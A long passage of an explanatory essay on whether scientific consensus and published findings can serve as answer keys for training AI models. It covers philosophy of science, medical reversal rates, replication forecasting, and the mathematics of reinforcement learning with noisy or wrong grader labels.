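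The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that scientific claims earn trust through a social process of rigorous vetting, and that consensus is a crucial indicator that a matter has been settled, according to Harvard University's *Why Trust Science?*. Undark's *Why Trust in Science Is Critical* quotes her as saying that accepted knowledge has "survived critical scrutiny". Diversity among scientists matters because people with the same background may all overlook the same weak assumption. One of the failures she examines, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Bookshelf Why Trust Science*, is the limited energy theory, a nineteenth-century idea that higher education would use up the energy women needed to bear children. The medical profession that discussed it was almost entirely male.

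Both accounts treat reliability as a matter of degree. Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, proposes a threshold instead in *How to identify a scientific fact* (Oxford University Press, 2022). He holds that a claim will last if more than 95% of the relevant scientists accept it as a result of scientific work, and if their community is large, international and diverse. The scientists must also be willing to state the claim without hedging and call it an established fact. He argues that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned.

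The best support for trusting scientific consensus comes from claims that scientists accepted on indirect evidence and later confirmed by direct observation. Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, cites continental drift, the hexagonal benzene ring and the double helix of DNA. Geologists agreed that continents move before instruments could measure the movement as it happened, and later measurements showed they were right.

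The diversity condition is the weakest part of Vickers's criteria for a scientific fact. Nineteenth-century physicists accepted several fundamental claims that turned out to be false. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies that these cases don't count because nearly all of the physicists were wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He says the condition can be this strict because the criteria are meant to be sufficient for a fact, not necessary. That is logically sound, but anyone who can decide afterwards that a community was too uniform can explain away almost any failure. It is also unclear whether a more diverse group of physicists would have doubted Newton in 1880, before the experiments that challenged his theories.

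The strength of a perfect record also depends on how many claims were checked. If someone drew 30 claims at random from those that met the criteria long ago and found that all had survived, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. It would take 300 surviving claims to lower that limit to 1%. Vickers lists 30 established facts, but he chose them as good examples rather than at random, so they can't establish even the 10% limit.

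Vickers's examples show how to word an answer key. The claim "smoking causes cancer" is compatible with many possible discoveries about how smoking does so, but those discoveries could much more easily refute "smoking causes cancer mainly by mechanism M". A developer who wants durable answers can ask for the general claim and leave out the mechanism unless specialists agree on that too. Finding out whether they agree is hard because few people have surveyed scientists on specific claims. Vickers is trying to set up an institute to run such surveys, and meanwhile suggests checking whether specialists still debate the claim at their conferences.

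### The argument from failed theories

The best-known argument against trusting accepted science comes from its history. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists a dozen once-successful theories whose central objects, as far as anyone can now tell, never existed. These objects include the humours of ancient medicine, the phlogiston that chemists thought burning released, and caloric, a fluid supposed to carry heat.

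Laudan's most troubling example is the luminiferous aether, because theories based on it were so successful. Fresnel's theory of light as waves in the aether implied that a small disc's shadow should have a bright spot at its centre. This sounded absurd, but experimenters found the spot. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Laudan guesses that for every successful theory that described real things, there were six that described things that don't exist. If that ratio held today, a well-tested modern theory would probably be wrong about what the world contains.

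The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* raises two objections to this inference. It is unclear where the ratio comes from, or even how to count theories. The inference also ignores the possibility that scientists now have better evidence than their predecessors did, as they plainly do in the case of humoral medicine. A prize essay from the Oxford Philosophical Society (2021) reports a count of 40 past theories, of which scientists still accept 29, have abandoned 6 and are debating 5. That is nearly five survivors for each failure, almost the reverse of Laudan's ratio. Any such count depends heavily on the choice of theories, so neither ratio is a usable error rate.

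Another reply is that scientists rarely throw out a whole successful theory. When they gave up the aether, they kept Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, which also follow from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields. An answer key from 1850 would therefore have been right about how much light a pane of glass reflects, even though it was wrong about what light is. Philosophers such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that scientists have generally kept the parts of old theories that produced their successes and discarded only the parts that didn't contribute to them.

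Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, argues in *Pyrrhic Victories* (2003) that such replies save the idea that science finds the truth only by giving up what made it worth defending. In later work, he objects that people use the current theory to pick out the "working parts" of an old one. They regard the parts that survived both as true and as the source of the old theory's success, so the true parts and the successful parts are bound to match. Psillos answers that a historian can study which assumptions a successful prediction needed without asking which of them survived. That may work for Fresnel's theory, but an overseer needs to know in advance which parts of today's theories to trust. A physicist in 1850 would have found it hard to predict that Fresnel's equations would outlast the aether.

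In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford describes the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats every rival they can think of, but this method is good only if they have thought of the true theory. Stanford argues that in the past they often had not. Physicists in 1850, for example, could compare Newton's theory of gravity with every rival they knew, but general relativity was not among them. This kind of error is almost perfectly correlated across experts, because none of them can consider an idea that nobody has had, so polling more experts would not reveal it.

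The argument is much weaker for claims that people can check more directly. According to Vickers, Stanford himself accepts that smoking causes cancer, and the dispute is mostly about theories of things nobody can observe. So an overseer has more reason to trust a consensus that a particular virus causes a disease than one about the basic constituents of matter, even if the same share of specialists supports each. Miller sees diversity as a partial remedy, since people with different backgrounds tend to think of different alternatives.

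### How often do accepted claims change?

Researchers have measured how often some kinds of accepted claims change, most thoroughly in medicine, where trials sometimes test treatments that doctors already use. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found that the practice was no better than an older or simpler alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. One reversal concerned hormone therapy, which many doctors had prescribed to protect women from heart disease after menopause.

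The 40% figure does not apply to medical practice as a whole, because researchers tend to run expensive trials of practices that somebody already doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. Not every reversed practice was a consensus in the sense used here, since doctors had adopted many of them because of a plausible mechanism or a few small studies. Some of the reversals may themselves be wrong, since a single trial can fail to replicate. In a larger search, Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) examined more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading medical journals and identified 396 reversals, or about 13%. Their percentage is lower because they divided by all the trials, including those of new treatments, so it is not evidence that medicine has improved. Dividing Prasad and colleagues' 146 reversals by all 1,344 articles on medical practices that they reviewed gives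 a similar 11%.

Clinical guidelines are closer to a consensus, because panels of specialists write them after reviewing the evidence. Neuman and colleagues (2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in American cardiology guidelines to the next edition. The panels kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9%, and left out 11%. An omitted recommendation isn't necessarily wrong, so the share that specialists came to doubt is between 9% and 20%. Panels can also keep a recommendation because nobody has tested it again.

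Panels were more likely to keep recommendations that had stronger evidence behind them. They kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81% of those based on one trial or on observational studies, and 74% of those based on expert opinion. All of these recommendations had the same official strength, so a model trained only on the guidelines' wording would learn to state them with equal confidence. A developer could avoid this by storing the level of evidence with each answer and giving less weight to answers based on expert opinion.

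Systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question, also go out of date. Shojania and colleagues (2007) checked 100 reviews for later evidence that would change them in an important way. They counted a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in an effect's size, or important news about harms or about who benefits. Such evidence appeared within 5.5 years of publication for half of the reviews, and within two years for 23%. For 7%, it was already available on the day the review was published.

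A review can correctly report a benefit and still become outdated when a later trial halves the estimate or finds a new side effect. A model scored against the old review would then lose marks for giving the better answer. By Shojania and colleagues' figures, about half the entries in a medical answer key would need changes after five or six years without updates. A developer could use the source dates that *ResearchQA* records to decide which answers to check first.

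Physicists publish a margin of error with each value, which allows a different kind of test of consensus. In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed the available measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was off by about four times his stated error. Several careful measurements in the 1930s had come out close to Birge's figure, so their agreement looked reassuring. Such clusters may form because experimenters look harder for mistakes when their result differs from the accepted one, and stop looking when it matches.

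Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), found that physicists had repeatedly understated the errors in their measurements of the speed of light and other constants. Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) extends this work to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If stated errors were accurate and followed the usual bell curve, two measurements would differ by more than five standard errors about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such differences up to 100,000 times as often, or up to about once in 17 comparisons. Medical researchers judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

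Still, Birge's value was wrong by only one part in 18,000. An answer key that accepted "about 300,000 kilometres per second" would have been right in 1941 and would be right now, but one that required the true value to lie between 299,772 and 299,780 would have been wrong both times. The physicists' value was accurate, but they were overconfident about its margin of error. For an overseer scoring both a model's answers and its confidence, published margins of error are a less reliable reference than published values.

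### Ulcers and cigarettes

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In the early 1980s, two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, argued that a bacterial infection caused most ulcers. Few specialists believed them. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria, developed stomach inflammation and recovered after treatment. Trials later showed that antibiotics could cure ulcers for good, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

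Miller uses this case to show how separate pressures can support the same mistake. In 1954 an eminent specialist, Eddy Palmer, published a study that seemed to refute the bacterial theory. Accepted physiology made it plausible that no bacteria could live in so much acid. Drug companies earned more from medicines that patients took for years than they would have from one course of antibiotics. Drugs that reduced acid also healed ulcers, which supported the acid theory, although the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

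The consensus that smoking causes lung cancer had much stronger opponents. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that 2 of 649 men with lung cancer in their British study had never smoked, compared with 27 of 649 similar patients without the disease. Over the following decades, the tobacco industry spent heavily to persuade the public that the question was still open. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, was a scientific ally of the industry. He suggested that some people might have genes that both made them want to smoke and gave them cancer.

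Other researchers tested the idea that a hidden cause, such as a gene, led people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that if smokers have nine times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers, such a cause could explain the whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers. It therefore could not be present in more than one in nine non-smokers, and nobody had found a gene with close to that difference. By then, British and American teams had also followed large groups of healthy people and recorded who fell ill, which ruled out the possibility that the link appeared only because cancer patients remembered their smoking differently. Laboratory workers had produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

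An observer in 1960 could have seen the difference between the ulcer and smoking cases without knowing how either would turn out. Thousands of doctors rejected the bacterial theory, but their confidence that the stomach was sterile rested largely on general physiology and on Palmer's study, which used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Their agreement on that point was therefore worth little more than one independent opinion. Other pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs decades earlier, and specialists had dismissed the reports without explaining them. The evidence on smoking came from several countries and from methods with different weaknesses, and the people with the most money at stake had a strong incentive to find a flaw.

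Before accepting a consensus as an answer, an overseer can at least look up how many separate sources of data the specialists rely on and whether anyone has seriously tested the main alternative. Two cases picked with hindsight cannot show how well these signs work in general.

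## Can people or machines predict which findings will fail?

Many entries in an answer key rest on one or two papers that nobody has tried to replicate. If forecasters could pick out the papers likely to fail, even a poor key would be useful. Suppose 40 of a key's 100 findings are wrong. If the errors could be anywhere, a developer has little choice but to use the whole key or none of it. But if forecasters mark 50 entries as doubtful and 35 of the errors are among them, the developer can drop those entries and keep the other 50, with only 5 errors. The developer could also give the doubtful entries less weight, or pay for replications of the most important ones.

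According to The New York Times, Adam Russell, who proposed the SCORE programme, hoped that such forecasts would become a kind of credit score for science. Two projects collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and three other teams built automated systems.

### Discussion groups and betting markets

The repliCATS project relied on structured discussion. The University of Melbourne's *repliCATS* page lists the steps as investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each group member first studies the claim alone and estimates the probability that it would replicate. The members then compare their estimates and reasons, and each makes a second estimate. Finally, a formula combines the individual estimates into one probability. The simplest formula is an average, but the project's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes the results of 38 formulas.

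Replication Markets had people bet as well as answer surveys. In a typical prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a claim replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the claim has an 80% chance of replicating, the trader expects an average profit of 20 cents from buying it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. If trading ends at 70 cents, the market's forecast is 70%. Unlike a simple average, a market gives more influence to people who are confident enough to bet more. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) offered forecasters play money to trade with and more than $100,000 in real payouts for the most accurate.

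A market can settle its bets only when somebody replicates the study, which would happen for very few of the 3,000 papers. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, therefore planned to try peer prediction as well, which scores a forecaster's answers by comparing them with other people's rather than with the replication's outcome. This makes it possible to pay for forecasts that nobody will check, but it cannot reliably penalise a mistake that most forecasters share.

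### How often human forecasters are right

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared both projects' forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. At best, Replication Markets was right about 28 of them (76%) and repliCATS about 29 (78%). The Center for Open Science publicised these figures, but they come from whichever forecasting method turned out to be most accurate for each project. The median accuracies, 73% for the markets and 68% for repliCATS, are a better guide to what an overseer could expect without knowing the outcomes.

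About half of SCORE's papers replicated, so someone who always guessed the more common outcome without reading the papers would probably have scored between 50% and 60% on the 37 replications. Both projects' median scores are higher than that, but each has a margin of error of about 15 points. Their forecasts also ranked papers moderately well. If we randomly pick one paper that replicated and one that failed, there is about a 76% chance that the one that replicated had the higher forecast, compared with 50% for random forecasts.

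Earlier projects had similar results. In pooled data on 103 findings, mostly from psychology and economics, markets predicted 73% of outcomes correctly and surveys 66% (figures cited in Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*). Always predicting failure would have been right 51% of the time.

The markets' predictions of failure were much more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings they predicted would fail, 28 did, while only 47 of the 72 they predicted would replicate did so. One reason is that traders were too optimistic on average, so a finding had to look very weak before its price fell below 50%. Some replications also had limited power and may have missed real effects. Even so, a developer who dropped the 31 findings with low prices would have raised the share that replicated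 from 49% to 65%, and discarded only three findings that did.

Chandrashekar and colleagues then tested markets and surveys on 28 classic experiments in social psychology and decision making. Each method predicted 18 outcomes correctly (64%), only two more than always predicting success would have, since 16 of the experiments replicated (57%). The correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.43, down from 0.58 in the pooled data. With 28 experiments, this drop could easily be due to chance. Eight of the forecasts were also unusually complicated, because success depended on several results at once.

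It is unclear whether good forecasters need much expertise. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports that beginners and more experienced participants both did better than chance after structured discussion, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. If that holds more widely, an overseer could recruit forecasters cheaply, though their errors would probably be correlated.

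### What the p-value already reveals

Forecasters may owe much of their success to the original paper's p-value. In the pooled data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated, compared with 28% of the others. Someone who predicted success only for findings at or below that threshold would have been right 73% of the time, as often as the markets. But market prices also distinguished between findings on the same side of the threshold.

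Counting correct predictions ignores such detail, since a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. The Brier score takes confidence into account:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The score for a forecast is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who knows nothing about the claims can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than an uninformed guess.

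The score has three parts:

Brier score = r(1 − r) + calibration error − resolution

Here r is the share of claims that replicate, and r(1 − r) measures how uncertain the outcomes are. Calibration error is the gap between each stated probability and how often claims given that probability replicate. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that fail. If half of all claims replicate, forecasting 50% for every claim gives perfect calibration but no resolution. An overseer choosing which entries to trust needs resolution most, because anyone with enough past outcomes can correct forecasts that are always ten points too high.

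Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used p-values to forecast the probability that a finding will replicate. They used the published results in a field to estimate how common true effects of different sizes are, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. For a finding with a given p-value, they then calculated how likely each true effect size was, multiplied that by the chance that a replication would detect an effect of that size, and added up the products.

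For example, suppose that true effects in a field are either one or three standard errors in size, and that the small ones are three times as common. A finding with a p-value of 0.05 then has a 76% chance of reflecting a small effect and a 24% chance of reflecting a large one. A replication with the same sample size would detect a small effect 17% of the time and a large one 85% of the time, so the finding's overall chance of replicating is about 33%. For a finding with a p-value of 0.001, that chance is 72%.

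Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 would replicate 25% of the time in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% among social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. These estimates assume a replication no larger than the original study. Such a replication would be significant only half the time even if the published effect were exactly right, and results that barely reach significance usually overstate the effect. The low rates therefore do not mean that most such findings are false.

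Vu and Faridani adjusted the formula for the replications' actual sample sizes and tested it on 70 studies. Its Brier score was 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets. The formula did better in economics, the markets did better in social science, and they tied in psychology. A difference of 0.004 on 70 studies is too small to show that the formula is better, but the formula needs no forecasters, so a developer could apply it to any finding in an answer key with a reported p-value. Both scores are much closer to 0.25, the score for guessing 50% every time, than to zero, a perfect score, so neither method is close to replacing replication.

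### From SCORE's machines to a public competition

SCORE's three automated systems were worse than its human forecasters at predicting which claims would replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems, which used methods such as simulated markets of trading bots and analysis of a paper's arguments. Because few replication outcomes were available, the teams designed the systems to predict human experts' judgements of each claim. The systems' scores roughly matched the spread of those judgements, but didn't separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. An overseer who tested the systems only against the experts would have overestimated how well they predicted replication.

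These systems came from a programme that started in 2019, so they say little about what newer AI can do. The Predicting Replicability Challenge, which the Center for Open Science launched in 2025, is a better test. In each of its three rounds, teams received the results of past replications as training data and gave every new claim a probability of replicating. The Center for Open Science reports these results, using each team's best model:

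| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth | – | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth | – | 33% | 29% |
| Gap between those two rates | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

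*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on two rounds of forecasts of whether claims would replicate, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in round one to 63% in round two. Always predicting success would have scored 52% and 55%, so the round-one forecasts were almost useless. More data, better methods and stronger teams may all have contributed to the improvement, because teams in round two could also train on the outcomes from round one, and seven of the 15 teams were new. The best models in round two did at least as well as some earlier attempts to predict the same claims.

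A developer might use such forecasts to choose which claims to include in an answer key. In round two, dropping the bottom-rated fifth of claims would have raised the share that replicated from 55% to only about 60%. Keeping only the top-rated fifth would have raised it to 78%, but left far fewer claims. A developer who had to choose a model in advance would probably have done somewhat worse, because the table uses the models that turned out to have the lowest Brier scores.

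The teams did worse in round three, mainly because their forecasts were less well calibrated. The claims in that round came from a separate project on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. With only 41 claims, chance could also explain much of the decline. Still, an overseer should be wary of applying a forecasting model to a new field without some replications to check it against. Machine learning has no measured replication rate, so nobody can yet say whether a 70% forecast for an AI safety paper is too high.

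The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before automated prediction becomes a workable way to evaluate research. Scoring that low requires distinguishing well between claims that will replicate and claims that won't. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who separated the top and bottom fifths as well as the teams did in round two, but could not distinguish among the other claims, would score about 0.23. The forecaster could get just below 0.20 by sorting claims into two equal groups with replication rates of 73% and 27%.

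Language models can also simulate a study's participants. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, generated artificial responses to 14 behavioural studies and checked whether they supported the original findings. The best model had an F1 score of 77%, a measure that combines the share of relevant cases a method finds with the share of its flagged cases that are relevant. But nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so always predicting replication would score 78% if replication counts as the relevant case.

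### Markets that mix people and algorithms

Combining people and algorithms could help if they make different mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 SCORE claims in six fields. Its trading bots had learned from 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. In April 2023, 97 researchers traded alongside the bots in 12-hour markets. The researchers also traded without bots on 15 of the claims, and the bots traded alone on all 30.

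Chakravorti and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that mixed markets of people and bots consistently matched or beat the alternatives. The bot-only markets predicted success for every claim and were right on 17 of 30, while the mixed markets were right on 16. On the 15 claims that all three kinds of market covered, the mixed markets were right on 7, the bot-only markets on 8 and the people-only markets on 9 or 10 (one claim's reported price contradicts its reported prediction). However, the mixed markets had smaller average errors than the bot-only markets in four of the six fields.

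According to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, outperforming bots that never predict failure is weak evidence for markets that mix people and bots, and the experiment had only five claims per field and no estimates of uncertainty. It was too small to show that mixing people and algorithms is a bad idea, and better algorithms now exist. But adding a weak forecaster can make a market worse, because when bots always predict success, people have to spend money pushing the price back down.

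### Can one score show how far to trust a paper?

Even an accurate forecast of replication would cover only one way a finding can fail. SCORE also tested whether results were reproducible and analytically robust. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found that replicability, reproducibility and robustness were only weakly related, with pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably inaccurate, because whether a claim was tested for robustness depended partly on whether its results had been reproduced.

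An overseer can infer little from a correlation of 0.30. If half of all papers pass each of two tests and the tests have a correlation of 0.30, a paper that passes one has a 65% chance of passing the other. Human and machine forecasts had a median correlation of only 0.23 with replication, which would give a 62% chance by the same calculation. Other possible signs of credibility had a median absolute correlation of 0.08 with the repeatability measures.

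Fields also rank differently on different measures. Education had SCORE's highest replication rate (63%) but its lowest reproducibility rate (25%). Economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) but almost the highest reproducibility rate (70%). The estimates are imprecise, but averaging the two measures into a single trustworthiness score would give education 44% and economics 57%, and would hide that their papers may fail for different reasons.

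These correlations may understate how closely the underlying qualities are related, because one replication is a noisy measure of whether a finding is replicable, and noise makes any correlation look smaller. But an overseer has only the noisy measures, so it is safer to store them separately and use the one that fits the question. If a model has to report what a dataset shows, the most useful checks are whether the paper's numbers are reproducible and whether other reasonable analyses agree. A forecast of replication matters more when the model has to predict what will happen to new people.

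## What does a model learn from judgements that are partly wrong?

A developer may have to train a model on an answer key without knowing which entries are wrong. The harm these errors do depends on their pattern as well as their number. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of answers, but a model can learn a mistake that the grader makes every time.

### How a model learns from a fallible grader

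In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader marks them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A common one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question about drug X, the invented blood-pressure treatment, and the grader accepts three, marking them 1 and the rest 0. GRPO subtracts the average mark (0.375) from each mark and divides by the standard deviation (0.48), so each accepted answer scores about +1.3 and each rejected one about −0.8. If the grader accepts or rejects all eight, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

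Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when some of the marks are wrong. The outcome depends on Youden's index, J, the rate at which the grader accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that tosses a coin, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If p is the probability that the model answers a particular question wrongly, the equation of motion is

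dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Both are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, p falls towards zero, however weak the grader is. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is below zero, training makes wrong answers more and more common.

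Judging by their agreement rate, the AI safety researchers who compared research proposals were right at most 62% of the time at first. A grader who is 62% accurate on both right and wrong answers accepts 62% of the right ones and 38% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.24. At 80% accuracy, J is 0.60. If the model starts with an even split of right and wrong answers, σ is 0.5 for both graders and for a perfect one, and the equation reduces to dp/dt = −ηJ/8. Compared with a perfect grader, learning therefore starts about 4.2 times slower at 62% accuracy and about 1.7 times slower at 80%.

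The same equation shows that the delay grows as the model improves:

| Share of answers still wrong | Slowdown, grader right 80% of the time | Slowdown, grader right 62% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 4.2 times |
| 10% | 2.4 times | 6.8 times |
| 1% | 6.8 times | 20 times |

When nearly all the answers are right, a perfect grader gives nearly uniform marks, so σ is small and the rare wrong answer stands out. A noisy grader also rejects some right answers, which makes the wrong ones harder to distinguish. Rad and colleagues write that training with a grader whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps, but by their equation this is true only when right and wrong answers are about evenly split.

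The researchers tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 programming problems. An automatic checker supplied the true verdicts, and they flipped some of them at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 new problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
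| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change at zero is as sharp as the theory predicts. A grader only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of the model's ability.

At a J of 0.3, a strict grader did better than a lenient one. The equation suggests that this is because a strict grader accepts very few answers on a question the model gets wrong 87% of the time, which makes σ small and gives each acceptance a large effect. On such a question, the model would learn about 2.3 times as fast from the strict grader. Once nearly all the answers are right, it would learn faster from the lenient one.

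The experiment is weaker evidence that noise changes only the speed of learning, because it ended after 1,410 steps, too early to tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Developers also often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, training with this penalty settles at a balance point that depends on J, so a poor grader lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

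### Why a good average can mislead

The equation applies to one question at a time, but developers usually measure a grader's accuracy over a whole test. Suppose a key to 100 yes-or-no questions is wrong on 10 of them, and a program applies it perfectly. If the model starts with an even split of answers, the program accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so J averages 0.8. But J is 1 on 90 questions and −1 on the other 10. If the model learned each question separately, it would end up wrong on those 10. A grader who used a correct key but misread one answer in ten at random would also have a J of 0.8, and the model could eventually get all 100 right.

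Open questions have many possible wrong answers, so a wrong answer key does less direct damage. If the key is wrong, the program never accepts the right answer, and J is minus the share of wrong answers that match the key. J is −0.2 if a fifth of them match and zero if none do, in which case the model learns nothing from that question.

The average still helps predict how the model will do on questions it has not seen. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 40% of the training questions. This made J −1 on those questions and +1 on the others, for an average of 0.2. The model's accuracy on new mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the marks were correct. When the researchers reversed the marks on half of the questions, making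 the average zero, the model failed to learn.

A likely explanation is that right answers to different problems depend on the same skills, while there are many unrelated ways to be wrong. The model can therefore apply what it learns from correctly marked questions to new ones, but not most of what it learns from incorrectly marked questions. This protection would be much weaker if the marking errors had something in common, such as overestimating the benefits of drugs. It also depends on the model. The performance of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the researchers reversed the marks on only 30% of the questions.

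### What wrong labels cost

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 labels from an answer key that was supposedly 100% wrong and found that 8 were right. In a well-known experiment, a model trained on that key had come within 5% of the accuracy it reached with a correct key on a standard mathematics test, and some researchers had concluded that label quality hardly matters. The correct labels had been counted as wrong because some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one, or because the software had failed to recognise two forms of the same answer. A fuller check, by AI models and people, removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong ones.

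Training on this cleaned-up set of wrong labels lowered accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points compared with training on correct labels. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and kept falling steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, so Zhu and Kang found no error rate that was safe.

Zhu and Kang then measured the effect of errors that people had made by accident. BIRD is a widely used set of questions in ordinary language, each paired with a database query that should answer it. They checked 600 of the pairs and corrected 372. Five models trained on the corrected pairs were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than the same models trained on the originals. This is a strong reason for a developer with a small answer key to pay people to check it.

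These findings and those of Rad and colleagues can both be right, because the two groups studied different errors. Rad and colleagues drew a new random error for each answer, so J was the same on every question. In Zhu and Kang's data, a wrong label stayed wrong throughout training, so J was zero or negative on that question. Which kind of error is normal in practice depends on the anchor. A false finding in an answer key produces the same wrong mark every time, as in Zhu and Kang's experiments. A tired physician who occasionally misreads an answer makes errors closer to the random ones in Rad and colleagues' study.

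The model trained only on wrong labels still became more accurate on its first attempts than it had been before training. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in the required box, so it had probably learned the format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used, may also have seen some of the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem in the main test, it could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The 8-to-10-point loss could therefore underestimate the loss for a model that has to learn something new from its labels.

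### Can a model see past a wrong label?

The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the model ever gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. Training on an active label rewards a mistake, whereas an inactive label only wastes the question. The researchers took a model with an average accuracy of 24.8% on six tests and trained it on 800 mathematics problems, varying the share of each kind of wrong label.

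| Share of labels wrong | Accuracy with inactive wrong labels | Accuracy with active wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Even 80 correct labels among 720 useless ones raised accuracy by more than 11 points. When the 720 wrong labels were active instead, the model ended up worse than it started.

Yang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on wrongly labelled problems rose at first, about as fast as on correctly labelled ones. With half the labels wrong and active, the model's most common answer became right on over 60% of the problems in both groups, before the wrongly labelled group fell behind. The reason is that all the questions share the model's parameters, so an adjustment that helps with one correctly labelled problem can help with others. In their theory, the model can tolerate wrong labels up to a share of

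γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n measure how strongly the correct and wrong labels push the model, and γ measures how well progress on correctly labelled questions carries over to the rest. If both kinds of label push equally hard and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

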